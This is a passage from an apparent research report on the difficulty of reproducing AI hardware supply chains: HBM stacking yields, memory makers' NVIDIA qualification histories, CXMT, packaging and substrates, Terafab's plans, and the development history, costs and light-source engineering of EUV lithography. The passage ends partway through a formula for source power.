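The target of 99% per layer is hard to meet because each layer has so many connections. DonanımHaber's *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı*, a Turkish news report on Chinese memory, gives a figure of about 3,000 TSVs per HBM chip. If one broken connection ruined a chip, only about three connections in a million could fail if 99% of chips were to work. Manufacturers add spare connections so that a chip can still work when some fail. SK hynix's HBM2 could already reroute signals around faulty lines.

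*CATCH* (2025), a tool for estimating the cost of systems built from several chips, splits the same problem into three parts. It calculates assembly yield from the chance that every pin bonds, the chance that every die is aligned, and, for hybrid bonding, the chance that no particle lies between the surfaces:

Y = (Y_bond)^(number of pins) × (Y_alignment)^(number of dies) × 1/(1 + D·A)

Here D is the number of harmful particles per unit of area and A is the bonded area. For a die of 1 cm², a 99% chance of a clean surface requires D of about 0.01 per square centimetre, or about seven harmful particles on a 300 mm wafer. With ten times as many, 91% of the surfaces would be clean, and only 32% of twelve-layer stacks would have no harmful particles in any layer.

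These numbers determine how large a memory fab an independent project would need. At the earlier figure of 14 Rubin-sized accelerators per logic wafer, a small logic fab making 10,000 wafers a month would need memory for 140,000 accelerators, at 96 DRAM chips each. If each DRAM wafer gave 500 good chips, a round number for illustration, and 70% of stacks worked, the project would need about 38,000 DRAM wafers a month, almost four times the number of logic wafers.

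### How long the incumbents took to satisfy NVIDIA

A finished stack still has to pass the customer's tests, known as qualification. The customer mounts the memory beside its own processor and checks the memory's speed, heat and reliability, which takes months.

SK hynix and the chip designer AMD developed the first HBM built with TSVs in 2014. Eight years later, SK hynix became the sole supplier for NVIDIA's H100, the processor that much of the AI industry used after 2022. The last step, customer evaluation, took only seven months. SK hynix announced HBM3 in October 2021, and Park (2022), in *SK Hynix to supply industry’s best-performing DRAM to Nvidia*, reported by 9 June 2022 that NVIDIA had finished evaluating it.

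Those seven months came after years of development. HBM3 had the tightest spacing between connections that SK hynix had attempted, and its packaging engineers found a defect they had never seen. One engineer recalled that after hundreds of experiments the team still had not found the cause. Other departments had to help with the tests. The company was also negotiating the HBM3 standard with JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory specifications. A newcomer could read the published standard but would have to find the causes of defects itself.

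Micron took about four years to go from its first HBM, in 2020, to its first large order from NVIDIA. In 2022 it had 10% of the market, against 50% for SK hynix and 40% for Samsung, according to TechPowerUp's *HBM Supply Leader SK Hynix's Market Share to Exceed 50% in 2023*. Micron then concentrated on HBM3E. It sent NVIDIA its first samples at the end of July 2023, according to TrendForce (2024), and had begun volume production for NVIDIA's H200 by February 2024.

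Samsung had a quicker start. NVIDIA first used HBM in its P100 processor in 2016, and Samsung supplied the memory within months of beginning to make it. Samsung did not repeat that early success with HBM3E.

| Company | Product | Ready or sent to customers | Acceptance by NVIDIA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | HBM3 | October 2021 | By June 2022 | About 8 months |
| Micron | HBM3E, 8 layers | July 2023 | By February 2024 | About 7 months |
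| Samsung | HBM3E, 12 layers | February 2024 | Reported in September 2025 | About 19 months |

Samsung announced its twelve-layer HBM3E in February 2024. It sold HBM3E to AMD and Broadcom, but The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Passes NVIDIA HBM3E Quality Certification... Supply Resumes After 19 Months* reports that it repeatedly failed NVIDIA's tests. NVIDIA approved an eight-layer version only for the weaker processors it sold in China, according to SamMobile (2025). In May 2025 the bare chips reportedly passed, but the complete package failed in June on Samsung's third attempt, which suggests that good memory chips alone were not enough.

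The main fault was heat. TrendForce's *Samsung 12H HBM3e Reportedly Clears NVIDIA Tests After 18-Month Setback* (2025), citing the Korean Economic Daily, reports that Samsung fixed it by redesigning the underlying 1a DRAM chip. A problem that the customer found in the finished stack therefore required a change at the first stage of production. Another Korean outlet, Aju News, said at the time that NVIDIA had not yet given formal approval, so the 19-month figure may be slightly too low. SK hynix had begun mass production of the equivalent product a year earlier.

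Samsung entered this process with the largest DRAM business in the world, its own logic fabs and eight years of experience with HBM. A newcomer would have none of these. Requirements also change while a supplier is trying to meet them. NVIDIA asked its suppliers to raise the speed of HBM4 to 10 billion bits a second per connection, and Samsung, which had already shipped samples, had to develop a revised version.

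Samsung has since recovered. *Samsung's HBM4E yield tops 70%, sharpening AI memory race* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that yields of HBM4E, the next generation, had passed 70% in internal tests. *NVIDIA-minősítést kapott a Samsung HBM4E memóriája* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) relays a Korean report that NVIDIA finished testing HBM4E at the end of September, about four months after Samsung began shipping samples. Samsung has not confirmed this. If the report is right, the company cut its qualification time from 19 months to about four once it understood what had gone wrong.

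### CXMT, the main outside entrant

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) offers the best evidence of how long a newcomer takes. It began in Hefei, China, in 2016 with money from the city government and support from GigaDevice, a Chinese chip designer. Its first development budget was 18 billion yuan (about $2.7 billion), and plans for the Hefei fab complex later reached 150 billion yuan. CXMT had a head start from technical documents it acquired from Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009. It brought its first DRAM to market in 2019, and in late 2025 it applied to raise another 29.5 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock exchange.

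By the second quarter of 2026, CXMT had 10% of global DRAM revenue and was the fourth-largest supplier, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, which carries a Reuters report from October. CXMT took about ten years to reach that position, so a well-funded outsider could develop a competitive DRAM process, the first of the two problems.

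Stacking has gone less well. CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024 and planned to start limited production by the end of 2026. Reuters' sources said only 20% to 30% of its output met the specification, against about 70% at SK hynix. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3. The company has sent customers a second version with changes meant to raise the yield.

If CXMT's stacks have eight layers and stacking causes all the losses, the stack formula implies that a yield of 20% to 30% means each layer is stacked successfully 82% to 86% of the time. On the same assumptions, SK hynix's 70% yield would require about 96%. The real gap in stacking is probably smaller, because some of the failures must come from the memory chips themselves. DonanımHaber, which reports similar yields for CXMT's earlier HBM3, attributes the low yields to problems with making TSVs and with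 aligning and joining the layers.

CXMT trails in both DRAM and stacking partly because US export controls keep it from buying some of the most advanced equipment. An AI project in the United States or an allied country could buy those tools, so CXMT's record overstates the time the project would need to reach the same point. But the project would lack the Qimonda documents and the decade of ordinary memory sales that CXMT learned from.

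China's AI chip designers want the memory even at these yields. The United States restricted exports of advanced HBM to China in December 2024, and buyers there now pay several times the normal price through unofficial channels. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the designer Cambricon were evaluating CXMT's product and could use it in commercial chips in 2027.

A project that valued independence more than profit could make the same choice. If the cost of memory rose in inverse proportion to its yield, a fall in yield from 70% to 25% would make memory 2.8 times as expensive. Epoch AI estimates memory's share of component spending at 63% for 2025, so total component spending would a little more than double. An AI developer that could not get chips any other way might be able to afford that. Finding the extra wafers could be harder. The project in the earlier example, which needed 38,000 DRAM wafers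 a month at a 70% yield, would need about 108,000 at 25%.

CXMT's record suggests that a newcomer that buys its tools and develops its own process needs at least five or six years to make any HBM. CXMT took three years to sell its first DRAM, and more than two years to go from starting HBM3E development to limited production. A project that did these steps in sequence would end up where CXMT is in late 2026, with poor yields and a product a generation behind. CXMT took ten years to get there, partly because it spent several of them on ordinary memory. A licence from an existing memory maker, or a partnership with one, would shorten the work considerably, but only three companies make competitive HBM, and none has offered either.

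### Joining memory to the processor

The manufacturer then has to place the stacks beside the processor dies. In TSMC's CoWoS method, both sit on a silicon interposer, which TSMC makes with older lithography tools because its wires are many times wider than those in a 3 nm chip. Machines place the processor dies and memory stacks face down on the interposer, solder them through bumps a few tens of micrometres apart, and fill the space around them with resin. TSMC then thins the interposer wafer, cuts it apart and mounts each piece on a substrate, a small multilayer circuit board that connects the accelerator to the rest of the computer.

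Size is the main difficulty in joining the memory to the processor. Two Rubin dies and eight memory stacks take up about three times the area that a scanner can print in one exposure. TSMC can stitch several exposures together, but for the largest accelerators it uses a layer of resin with small silicon bridges embedded where the dies exchange data. Larger assemblies bend more as they heat and cool, so the solder joints at their edges are more likely to crack.

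Other companies have comparable methods. Intel's embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB) puts small pieces of silicon inside the substrate, so it needs no large interposer. Samsung sells its own version, and ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States package chips for customers that have no packaging lines. A project that could not get capacity from TSMC would therefore have more alternatives than it would for leading-edge logic or HBM.

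### Substrates and glass cloth

An insulating film separates the substrate's layers of copper wiring, and nearly all of it comes from the Japanese food company Ajinomoto. Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan are among the few companies that can make the largest substrates.

Woven glass cloth in the core of the substrate keeps it stiff. Silicon barely expands when heated, while ordinary circuit boards expand several times as much. Over a package 70 mm wide, a difference in expansion of ten parts per million per degree adds up to 0.14 mm when the package cools by 200 °C, roughly the distance between neighbouring solder bumps. Makers of AI accelerators therefore use T-glass, which expands very little. The Japanese company Nitto Boseki makes most of it, and chip companies have competed for its output since 2025.

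A new packaging plant would need this film and cloth from its first day. They cost little per accelerator, but replacing them would mean reaching the furthest degree of independence.

### Is packaging easier to reproduce than memory?

TSMC has added packaging capacity much faster than memory companies can add wafers. It roughly doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2024 and set out to double it again in 2025. Capacity was about 35,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 75,000 a year later, by industry estimates. TSMC expanded this quickly partly by reusing buildings, including a display factory it bought from Innolux in 2024. SK hynix, by comparison, plans to expand from about 550,000 DRAM wafers a month to one million by 2030, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Advances DRAM and NAND Roadmap* (2026). That is about 16% a year, though from a much larger base.

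A new packaging plant also takes less time than a new fab. Amkor started building a packaging campus in Arizona in October 2025 and plans to begin production in early 2028, a little over two years later. Recent logic fabs have taken at least three and a half years. A newcomer would need longer than Amkor, which already knows how to package chips, but would be working with much larger features than those in a logic fab and with tools that several suppliers sell.

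China's experience supports this. Its AI chip designers already have domestic companies that can do advanced packaging, but Reuters' sources said a memory shortage is why the designers have struggled to raise output.

Joining finished HBM stacks to a processor is easier than stacking the memory dies inside them, because each accelerator needs only about ten placements and the manufacturer can test every part beforehand. If each placement works 99% of the time, about 90% of the accelerators survive. A failed assembly is still expensive, because it can destroy two processor dies and eight good stacks. TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* argues that packaging increasingly constrains the supply of HBM, but it counts the stacking inside HBM as packaging, and that is the step CXMT finds hardest.

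An independent project should therefore expect to reproduce packaging years before memory. It could build its own packaging line with bought tools in perhaps three years and buy HBM in the meantime, if one of the three suppliers agreed to sell.

### Terafab's memory plans

Terafab's target is about 700,000 memory wafers a month. Tom's Hardware compares this with Samsung's entire DRAM capacity, which analysts estimated last year at 650,000 to 700,000 wafers a month, and calculates that the target is equivalent to three and a half fabs the size of SK hynix's plant in Wuxi, China. Some of Terafab's wafers might be flash memory rather than DRAM, so the comparison is approximate.

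The 700,000 DRAM wafers a month could be a reasonable match for the more than 300,000 logic wafers planned. If all the logic wafers went into accelerators like Rubin, they would need about 1.2 million DRAM wafers a month on the earlier assumptions, but cars and robots need much less memory per chip.

Terafab's planned speed is harder to believe. SK hynix, one of the world's most experienced memory companies, expects its first fab in the Korean city of Yongin to open in early 2027 and to add about 360,000 DRAM wafers a month in the first half of 2030. That would be roughly half of Terafab's target, added in about three years with a process that already works. Terafab would have to reach the full target within a few years of its first production, with a process it has not developed.

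Even in the first phase, spending the whole budget on logic would leave no money for a memory fab. That budget would buy capacity for 10,000 to 13,000 logic wafers a month, which would need about 38,000 to 50,000 DRAM wafers a month to match. TechInsights' *Terafab's Memory Wall* (2026) calls memory the project's key question and considers two options, a partnership with Samsung, SK hynix or Micron and a process developed in-house. Terafab is considering technical help from a Taiwanese company, but it has not said whether it will make and stack DRAM itself or package chips that it buys.

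## How long did EUV lithography take to develop, and what did it cost?

A project with its own logic and memory fabs would still depend on ASML for EUV scanners unless it reached the third degree of independence, making its own tools. ASML's record is the best evidence of how long this takes. EUV lithography took 33 years to go from the first public results in 1986 to the first products in 2019, 22 years after ASML started its own programme. Published figures suggest development cost roughly $9 billion to $14 billion, including what ASML spent buying or investing in suppliers.

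### From the first images to a prototype

EUV lithography came out of research on X-ray telescopes and microscopes. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so EUV scanners need a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Hofman (2022), in *Making EUV*, a history published by ASML, traces the mirrors to Russian research in the 1970s. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT built on that research to project the first EUV images, which he presented in 1986. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, reports that the audience seemed unwilling to believe him. Also in 1986, AT&T's Bell Laboratories asked the US government for support. The reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need features as small as 0.1 micrometres, but chipmakers were printing smaller ones within two decades.

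Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory proposed an EUV lithography system in 1988, and Sandia and Bell Laboratories demonstrated one in the early 1990s. The US Department of Energy started a national programme in 1994 but soon cut its research budget and stopped funding the programme. Intel, which had approved $200 million for its own EUV research in 1992, paid to keep the researchers together.

In 1997 Intel, AMD and Motorola founded EUV LLC, a consortium that paid all the laboratories' EUV costs, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997). The article reported that the members wanted a first machine within 36 months. Intel announced that the group hoped to move EUV into factories in the early 2000s. The three-year programme became a six-year one, according to Gwyn and Wurm's *EUV LLC* (2008). The laboratories assembled their prototype at Sandia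 in 2001.

ASML began its own EUV programme in 1997 and joined the EUV LLC consortium two years later. The US government had effectively kept Japanese lithography companies out of the consortium, which left ASML with less competition. In 2001 ASML gave a small team modest resources to build a prototype. The team shipped two demonstration machines in 2006, one to the Belgian research centre imec and one to Albany, New York, where researchers made the first full-field test chips in 2008.

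### Why volume production came 13 years late

ASML shipped a pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010 and its first production system in 2013. Chipmakers first sold products made with EUV in 2019. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's programme, had predicted that volume production would start in 2006.

| Milestone | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| First prototype | 2000 | 2001 |
| Machine ready for a fab | 2004, later 2009 | 2013 |
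| Volume production | 2006 | 2019 |

The prototype, which could already print a pattern, was only about a year late. Almost all the delay came afterwards, when ASML had to make the machine print quickly, cheaply and without stopping.

The hardest problem was the light source. ASML's scanner makes EUV light by firing a laser twice at each of 50,000 tin droplets a second. Danny Brown, who leads the source's engineering, told Hofman that early success made the job look easier than it was. ASML needed 250 watts of EUV light to expose 125 wafers an hour, and its customers complained publicly that the company kept missing its own targets.

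Source power matters so much because it determines what each exposure costs. If a chipmaker writes off a $120 million scanner over five years and runs it 80% of the time, each exposure costs about $27 in machine time at 125 wafers an hour and about $340 at 10 wafers an hour. ASML estimates that a 7 nm chip needs nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV, the older method, so an EUV exposure can cost about four times as much as a DUV one before EUV loses its cost advantage.

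Downtime raises the cost in the same way. If the scanner in the example ran only 60% of the time, each exposure would cost a third more. The tin, the vacuum and the powerful laser made the machine harder to keep running. ASML's 2019 model, the NXE:3400C, was much more reliable than the one before it and raised output from 125 to 170 wafers an hour.

Masks and photoresists caused further delays. In 2005 researchers still listed supplying defect-free masks and protecting them from particles among EUV's unsolved problems. One defect on a mask can ruin the same part of every field it prints. Resists had to become sharper and more sensitive at the same time. A less sensitive resist needs more light, which slows printing further when the source is weak. Benschop also told Hofman that chipmakers needed one or two nodes to learn how to use the machine.

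Some of the delay had little to do with engineering. Chipmakers found ways to extend DUV lithography to 45 nm and below, so they could wait for EUV. Global chip sales fell 32% after the dot-com crash of 2001, which cut research budgets. By 2005 one conference speaker was predicting that "no one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV". The 22 years therefore overstate the engineering time, and a well-funded project that needed the machine urgently could avoid much of the waiting.

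### High-NA machines in 2026

ASML's newest scanners show how fast an experienced maker can introduce the next version. Their numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, is 0.55, up from 0.33. They can print features about 40% smaller, according to Reuters' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*.

In 2022 ASML expected chipmakers to use High-NA EUV machines in volume production in 2025. The first one shipped in 2023, but the first high-volume logic product did not come until July 2026. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was using High-NA for certain layers of some of its Panther Lake processors. Intel can also make those layers on its older EUV machines. Samsung and SK hynix plan to start production with High-NA in 2028, and TSMC in 2030.

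In September 2026, customers were running ten High-NA machines, and ASML was shipping or installing three more. According to 聯合新聞網's *ASML High NA EUV 走向量產 已有4家客戶完成裝機* (2026), these machines had exposed 1.35 million wafers and were available 84% of the time, against a goal of 93%. ASML expects availability to reach 90% by the end of the year, according to IT之家's *ASML：High NA EUV累计曝光超135万片晶圆，10台客户系统投运* (2026). Huang (2026) argues in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* that adoption now depends on whether chipmakers can justify the extra cost.

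### Who paid

Public agencies and chipmakers paid for most of the early research. The US defence research agency DARPA estimated that it spent $1 billion on advanced lithography from 1991 to 2005, though this included technologies competing with EUV. An online book, *The Fab visualizations*, puts the Department of Energy's spending at Sandia and Livermore at about $30 million by the mid-1990s. The Japanese government and the European Commission also supported their own programmes. EUV LLC committed $250 million, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Decades of innovation* gives a total of $300 million.

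| Source of money | Amount | Period | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | About $30 million | To the mid-1990s | EUV at Sandia and Livermore |
| DARPA | About $1 billion | 1991–2005 | Several kinds of lithography |
| Intel | $200 million | From 1992 | Its own research |
| EUV LLC | $250–300 million | 1997–2003 | EUV at three national laboratories |
| Intel, TSMC and Samsung | €1.38 billion | 2013–2017 | ASML's research on EUV and larger wafers |
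| ASML | €7.0 billion | 2015–2019 | All of the company's research |
| ASML, for Cymer | $2.5 billion | 2012–2013 | Purchase of the light-source maker |
| ASML, for Zeiss SMT | €1.76 billion | From 2016 | A 24.9% stake and further commitments |

Only part of the money that ASML's customers committed in 2012 went into EUV research. VerWey reports that Intel committed $4 billion and Samsung and TSMC $1 billion each. Most of that money bought shares, and ASML returned the entire €3.85 billion from the share sale to its other shareholders. Only €1.38 billion went into research, of which Intel paid €829 million, according to Semiconductor Digest, and not all of it was for EUV. TSMC's €276 million, for example, also covered tools for 450 mm wafers, a size the industry later dropped.

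ASML's research was the largest expense. The company spent €7.0 billion on research in the five years to 2019, including €2.0 billion in 2019 alone, but this included work on its DUV machines. If between half and all of it went to EUV, ASML spent $3.9 billion to $7.8 billion on EUV in those years (at $1.12 to the euro). Adding the early American programmes brings the total to between $4.4 billion and $9.4 billion, depending on how much of DARPA's money counts. The total excludes the customers' contribution, which probably paid for some of the ASML research already counted. It also excludes ASML's spending before 2015 and its suppliers' and customers' own research, so the true figure could be higher.

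ASML spent about as much on buying into suppliers as the lower estimate for research. It offered $2.5 billion for Cymer, the American maker of its light source, to speed up work on the last major obstacle. In 2016 it agreed to pay €1 billion for a quarter of Carl Zeiss SMT, the German maker of its mirrors, and committed another €760 million, according to *The Fab visualizations*. Both companies also had profitable DUV businesses, so these prices are not development costs, but a newcomer would still have to buy or build up the same skills.

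VerWey suggests that research programmes of this kind work best with $200 million to $300 million a year for five to ten years. The total of $1 billion to $3 billion would pay for the research stage but is much less than ASML needed to reach volume production.

### The price of a scanner

In 2001 ASML and Nikon expected to sell EUV machines for $15 million to $20 million. The pre-production machine that Samsung received in 2010 cost $120 million. A current standard model, the NXE:3800E, costs roughly $180 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Reuters gives about $200 million for a standard machine and $400 million for a High-NA machine. In the third quarter of 2026, 17 EUV systems brought in €4.1 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). That is about €240 million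 ($270 million) each, although the total may include a High-NA machine.

The seven scanners in the earlier example of a 20,000-wafer fab would cost $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion at $200 million to $270 million each, or 4–8% of the fab's $25 billion to $35 billion price. Developing a scanner to supply a single fab would therefore cost several times more than buying the machines. Developing one makes sense only for a project that cannot buy scanners or needs far more than ASML will sell to it.

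### What a follower can skip

A follower already knows which technology works. Early researchers tried wavelengths from 4 to 40 nm before settling on 13.5 nm. In 1997 an industry task force ranked EUV only fourth among the candidates to replace DUV. IBM, NTT and Canon spent years on X-ray lithography, and Nikon worked on electron-beam lithography until 2005. Photonics Online (1999) reported that ASML was also researching electron-beam and ion-beam lithography when it joined EUV LLC.

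A follower could also avoid the light source designs that ASML rejected. ASML's European partners considered synchrotrons, which are large particle accelerators, and ASML worked with several suppliers before choosing Cymer's design. The follower would know from the start to fire a laser at tin droplets and to hit each droplet twice.

Much of the physics is public. The standard technical history of EUV cites 1,035 publications by more than 2,800 authors. Using this published work could save a follower most of the 15 years between Kinoshita's talk and 2001, when ASML started building its prototype. At ASML's pace, the remaining work would take 18 years. More money could shorten the prototype stage, which took a small team five years.

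### What a follower cannot skip

The light source was the hardest part of EUV lithography to develop, but VerWey finds comparatively few papers on it, perhaps because the companies that developed it kept their methods secret. A later developer would know what source to build but would have to work out for itself how to keep it stable for months at a time.

Nikon's experience shows that a prototype and public knowledge do not guarantee success. Nikon was one of the world's leading lithography companies, and in 2007 it reported that it was about to ship two EUV machines. It stopped developing EUV in 2011 because the work had become too expensive. A state or AI project that did not need to make a profit might have continued, but it would probably start with less lithography experience than Nikon had.

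Machine hours are also hard to replace. Suppose a fault appears on average once in 2,000 hours of operation, and engineers need to see it five times to find its cause. One machine would take 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, while ten machines would take about six weeks. The engineers then have to fix the fault and rerun the machines to check the repair. A follower could save time by building more prototypes, but only if its suppliers could make enough mirrors and lasers for them.

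ASML can use reliability data from its older EUV machines, and it has applied its methods for diagnosing faults to the High-NA machines so that known problems do not recur. Even so, about three years passed between the first High-NA shipment and the first high-volume logic product. The original EUV machines took nine years to reach that point from the pre-production system of 2010. If a follower needed three to nine years for this stage and otherwise matched ASML's pace from 2001, it would need 12 to 18 years in total. It would also have to catch up with technology that is still improving. In April 2025, ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source, four times as powerful as the one that made EUV practical.

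These estimates assume that the follower can buy parts from experienced suppliers, as ASML does. VerWey reports that ASML makes only about 15% of an EUV machine itself and that 5,000 suppliers provide the rest. Zeiss solved the optics problem early enough that ASML could concentrate on the light source. A project without access to Zeiss or the German laser maker TRUMPF would also have to develop their skills. That would move it towards the fourth degree of independence, in which a project makes its own parts and materials.

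## What would it take to reproduce each part of an EUV scanner?

An EUV scanner works like a slide projector that uses mirrors and runs in a vacuum. A laser turns droplets of molten tin into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost many of their electrons, which gives off EUV light. A large curved mirror, the collector, gathers the light and sends it through a small opening called the intermediate focus. Four illumination mirrors then shape the beam and direct it onto the mask. The mask reflects the pattern onto six projection mirrors, which shrink it to a quarter of its size and print it on the wafer. Two moving tables, called stages, carry the mask and the wafer through the beam in step.

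Cymer makes the light source, TRUMPF the laser that drives it and Zeiss SMT the mirrors. A project seeking only the third degree of independence would hope to buy from all three. But ASML owns Cymer and a quarter of Zeiss SMT, so a rival would probably have to reproduce at least the source and the mirrors itself.

### How much light survives the mirrors

Ordinary mirrors barely reflect EUV light, so the scanner's mirrors carry 40 to 50 pairs of very thin molybdenum and silicon layers. Each pair reflects a little light, and the spacing makes the small reflections add up. *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (2026) puts the best result at about 70% per mirror. Between the intermediate focus and the wafer, the light reflects eleven times (four illumination mirrors, the mask and six projection mirrors). The share that arrives is

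0.70¹¹ ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. ASML's own figures fit this calculation. Van de Kerkhof, Yakunin and colleagues (2021), in *EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma*, report that a 250 W source delivers 50 W to the mask. That is 20%, the share that four mirrors at 67% would pass on.

Small differences in mirror reflectivity compound. If each surface reflected 69% instead of 70%, the wafer would get 15% less light. At 65%, only 0.9% of the light would reach the wafer, and the source would have to be 2.3 times as powerful to compensate. A newcomer with slightly worse mirrors therefore needs a much more powerful source than Cymer's.

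Source power then decides how many wafers the machine can print. Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*, a review by Cymer's engineers, calculate that 100 wafers an hour requires more than 200 W at the intermediate focus if the beam is on 60% of the time. Each wafer then takes 36 seconds, of which exposure takes 21.6 and moving the wafer takes 14.4. A stronger source shortens the exposure but not the movement. For the same resist and mirrors,

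wafers per hour = 3,600 / (14.4 + 4,320/P)

where P is the source power in watts. At 10 W the scanner would print 8 wafers an hour, at 100 W it would print 63, and at 250 W it would print 114, close to the 125 that ASML reports for its 250 W machines. At 1,000 W the formula gives only 192. ASML plans 330 with that source, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech*, so it will also have to move wafers faster and lose less light in the mirrors.

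A newcomer could try to use fewer mirrors. *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* describes a proposal by the physicist Tsumoru Shintake that uses two reflections to illuminate the mask and two to project its image. Including the reflection off the mask, the light would be reflected five times and 17% of it would remain, more than eight times as much as today. The design is estimated to cut the electrical power needed to make EUV light from 1 megawatt to about 80 kilowatts. No scanner on the market works this way, and fewer mirrors give designers fewer surfaces for correcting errors in the image.

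### Making light from tin

Cymer uses tin because it converts laser energy into 13.5 nm light more efficiently than the alternatives. *Advances in EUV light sources* (Farrar, La Fontaine et al., 2012) reports that solid tin converted 4–5% of the energy from a carbon dioxide laser, against at most 1% for xenon and 1.5% for lithium. Tin droplets are harder to hit than a solid block, but they scatter much less debris.

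A droplet generator uses high-pressure gas to push molten tin through a fine nozzle. The jet breaks into tiny drops, and about a hundred of them merge to form each droplet that reaches the laser. According to Fomenkov and colleagues, the finished droplets are 20 to 30 micrometres wide, travel at 60 to 120 metres a second and arrive within 2 micrometres of the same point.

The laser has to hit each tin droplet twice. Its main beam is about 100 micrometres wide at its focus, several times wider than the droplet, so most of a single pulse would miss. A weak first pulse spreads the droplet into a wider, thinner target. The main pulse then heats the tin to around 220,000 °C, according to Zeiss's *The light behind the digital age*, and the tin ions emit EUV light.

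Each explosion also pushes on the next droplet. In Cymer's 2012 tests, conversion held at about 3% up to 60,000 droplets a second and dropped sharply by 80,000. Faster droplets are farther apart, which is presumably part of how ASML's 1,000 W source can fire 100,000 a second.

The hardest specification for the light source to meet is steady output. A few per cent too much or too little light ruins the finest features, so the source has to keep its own error in the amount of light below 0.5%. Its controller does this by holding some power in reserve and adding it when pulses come out weak. In the sources Cymer had in the field in 2011, this reserve took up about 45% of the output.

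Igor Fomenkov, one of Cymer's leading engineers, began working on EUV sources in 1997, 21 years before the 250 W source went into production. Gigaphoton, a Japanese competitor, reached 118 W in late 2014, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, but only in a ten-minute test. Cymer includes a power figure in its own record only if the source holds the dose for at least an hour. A rival's source would have to pass that test at 250 W or more and then run for months in a customer's fab.

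### The drive laser

The drive laser is a carbon dioxide laser that emits infrared light with a wavelength of 10.6 micrometres. A small seed laser makes 50,000 short pulses a second, and a chain of amplifiers strengthens them to an average power of more than 20 kW. The laser usually stands in the basement below the cleanroom, and mirrors carry the beam up through the floor. Today's drive lasers reach up to 40 kW, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*.

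The laser pulses need the right shape and timing as well as enough power. Stray reflections inside the laser set off the amplifiers too early and use up energy meant for the next pulse. The tin makes this worse by reflecting some of the beam straight back. ASML says that blocking this feedback made stronger, steadier pulses possible.

Cymer's first commercial sources had no seed laser. The droplet itself acted as one of the laser's two end mirrors, so the laser fired automatically whenever a droplet crossed the beam. This timed each pulse exactly to its droplet, but engineers could not control the pulse's shape, and only about 0.8% of the laser energy became usable EUV light. Adding a seed laser and a first pulse to spread the droplet raised that share to about 2.5% by 2013, and a more powerful seed system raised it to 5% by 2015. In the same period, the laser's output rose from 17 kW in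 2012 to about 30 kW in factory tests.

A project without access to TRUMPF's carbon dioxide lasers might try solid-state lasers, which emit at about 1 micrometre. These are simpler, but nobody has proven one at full power in an EUV source. *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026) calls carbon dioxide lasers complex and expensive, but notes that the shorter wavelength has so far achieved less than 30% of its predicted efficiency. In Cymer's early tests on solid tin, the solid-state laser converted about half as much energy to EUV light as the carbon dioxide laser.

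A rival laser should run at more than 20 kW for weeks while firing at real tin droplets. Firing it into an absorber would show its power but not whether it can cope with light reflected from the droplets.

### Keeping the collector clean

The collector faces the plasma directly, with a hole in its centre for the laser beam. It is shaped like part of an ellipsoid, so light from one focus, where the laser hits the tin, converges at the other, the intermediate focus. Light strikes the middle and the edge at different angles, so the thickness of its layers has to vary across the surface. Farrar and colleagues measured an average reflectivity of just over 50%, well below that of the smaller mirrors.

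Tin damages the collector in two ways. Fast ions wear away its layers, and vapour and small particles coat it. Hydrogen gas in the chamber slows the ions and reacts with the deposited tin to form stannane, a gas that pumps can remove. Stannane also breaks down again when it touches a wall, which puts some of the tin back. Fomenkov and colleagues write the net cleaning rate as

K_net = K_formation × (1 − K_redeposition)

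where the last term is the share of tin that returns. Adding hydrogen helps only if the pumps take the stannane away quickly, and the gas itself absorbs 20–30% of the EUV light. The engineers therefore have to design the gas flow, the pumps and the mirror together.

Of the specifications, lifetime took longest to approach. In early 2011, a collector lost 10% of its reflectivity after 2 billion pulses, about 11 hours of continuous firing at 50,000 pulses a second. A year later, a collector with a new protective coating showed no loss after 28 billion pulses, or six and a half days. Cymer later passed 100 billion pulses, about 23 days. Its original target for critical parts was 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years.

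This work is hard to speed up. Testing twenty collectors at once shows how much they vary, but finding out how a collector holds up over six months takes six months. Every increase in source power also changes the plasma, so engineers have to adapt the collector's protection and test it again. A rival would succeed once its collector kept most of its reflectivity for months at full power in a chipmaker's fab.

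### Source power since 2007

Published power figures mean little unless they say where the power was measured. Power at the plasma is the light that the tin gives off, while power at the intermediate focus is the light that the scanner receives. The ratio between them follows from the parts described so far:

P = P_laser × CE × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.75 × (1 − r)

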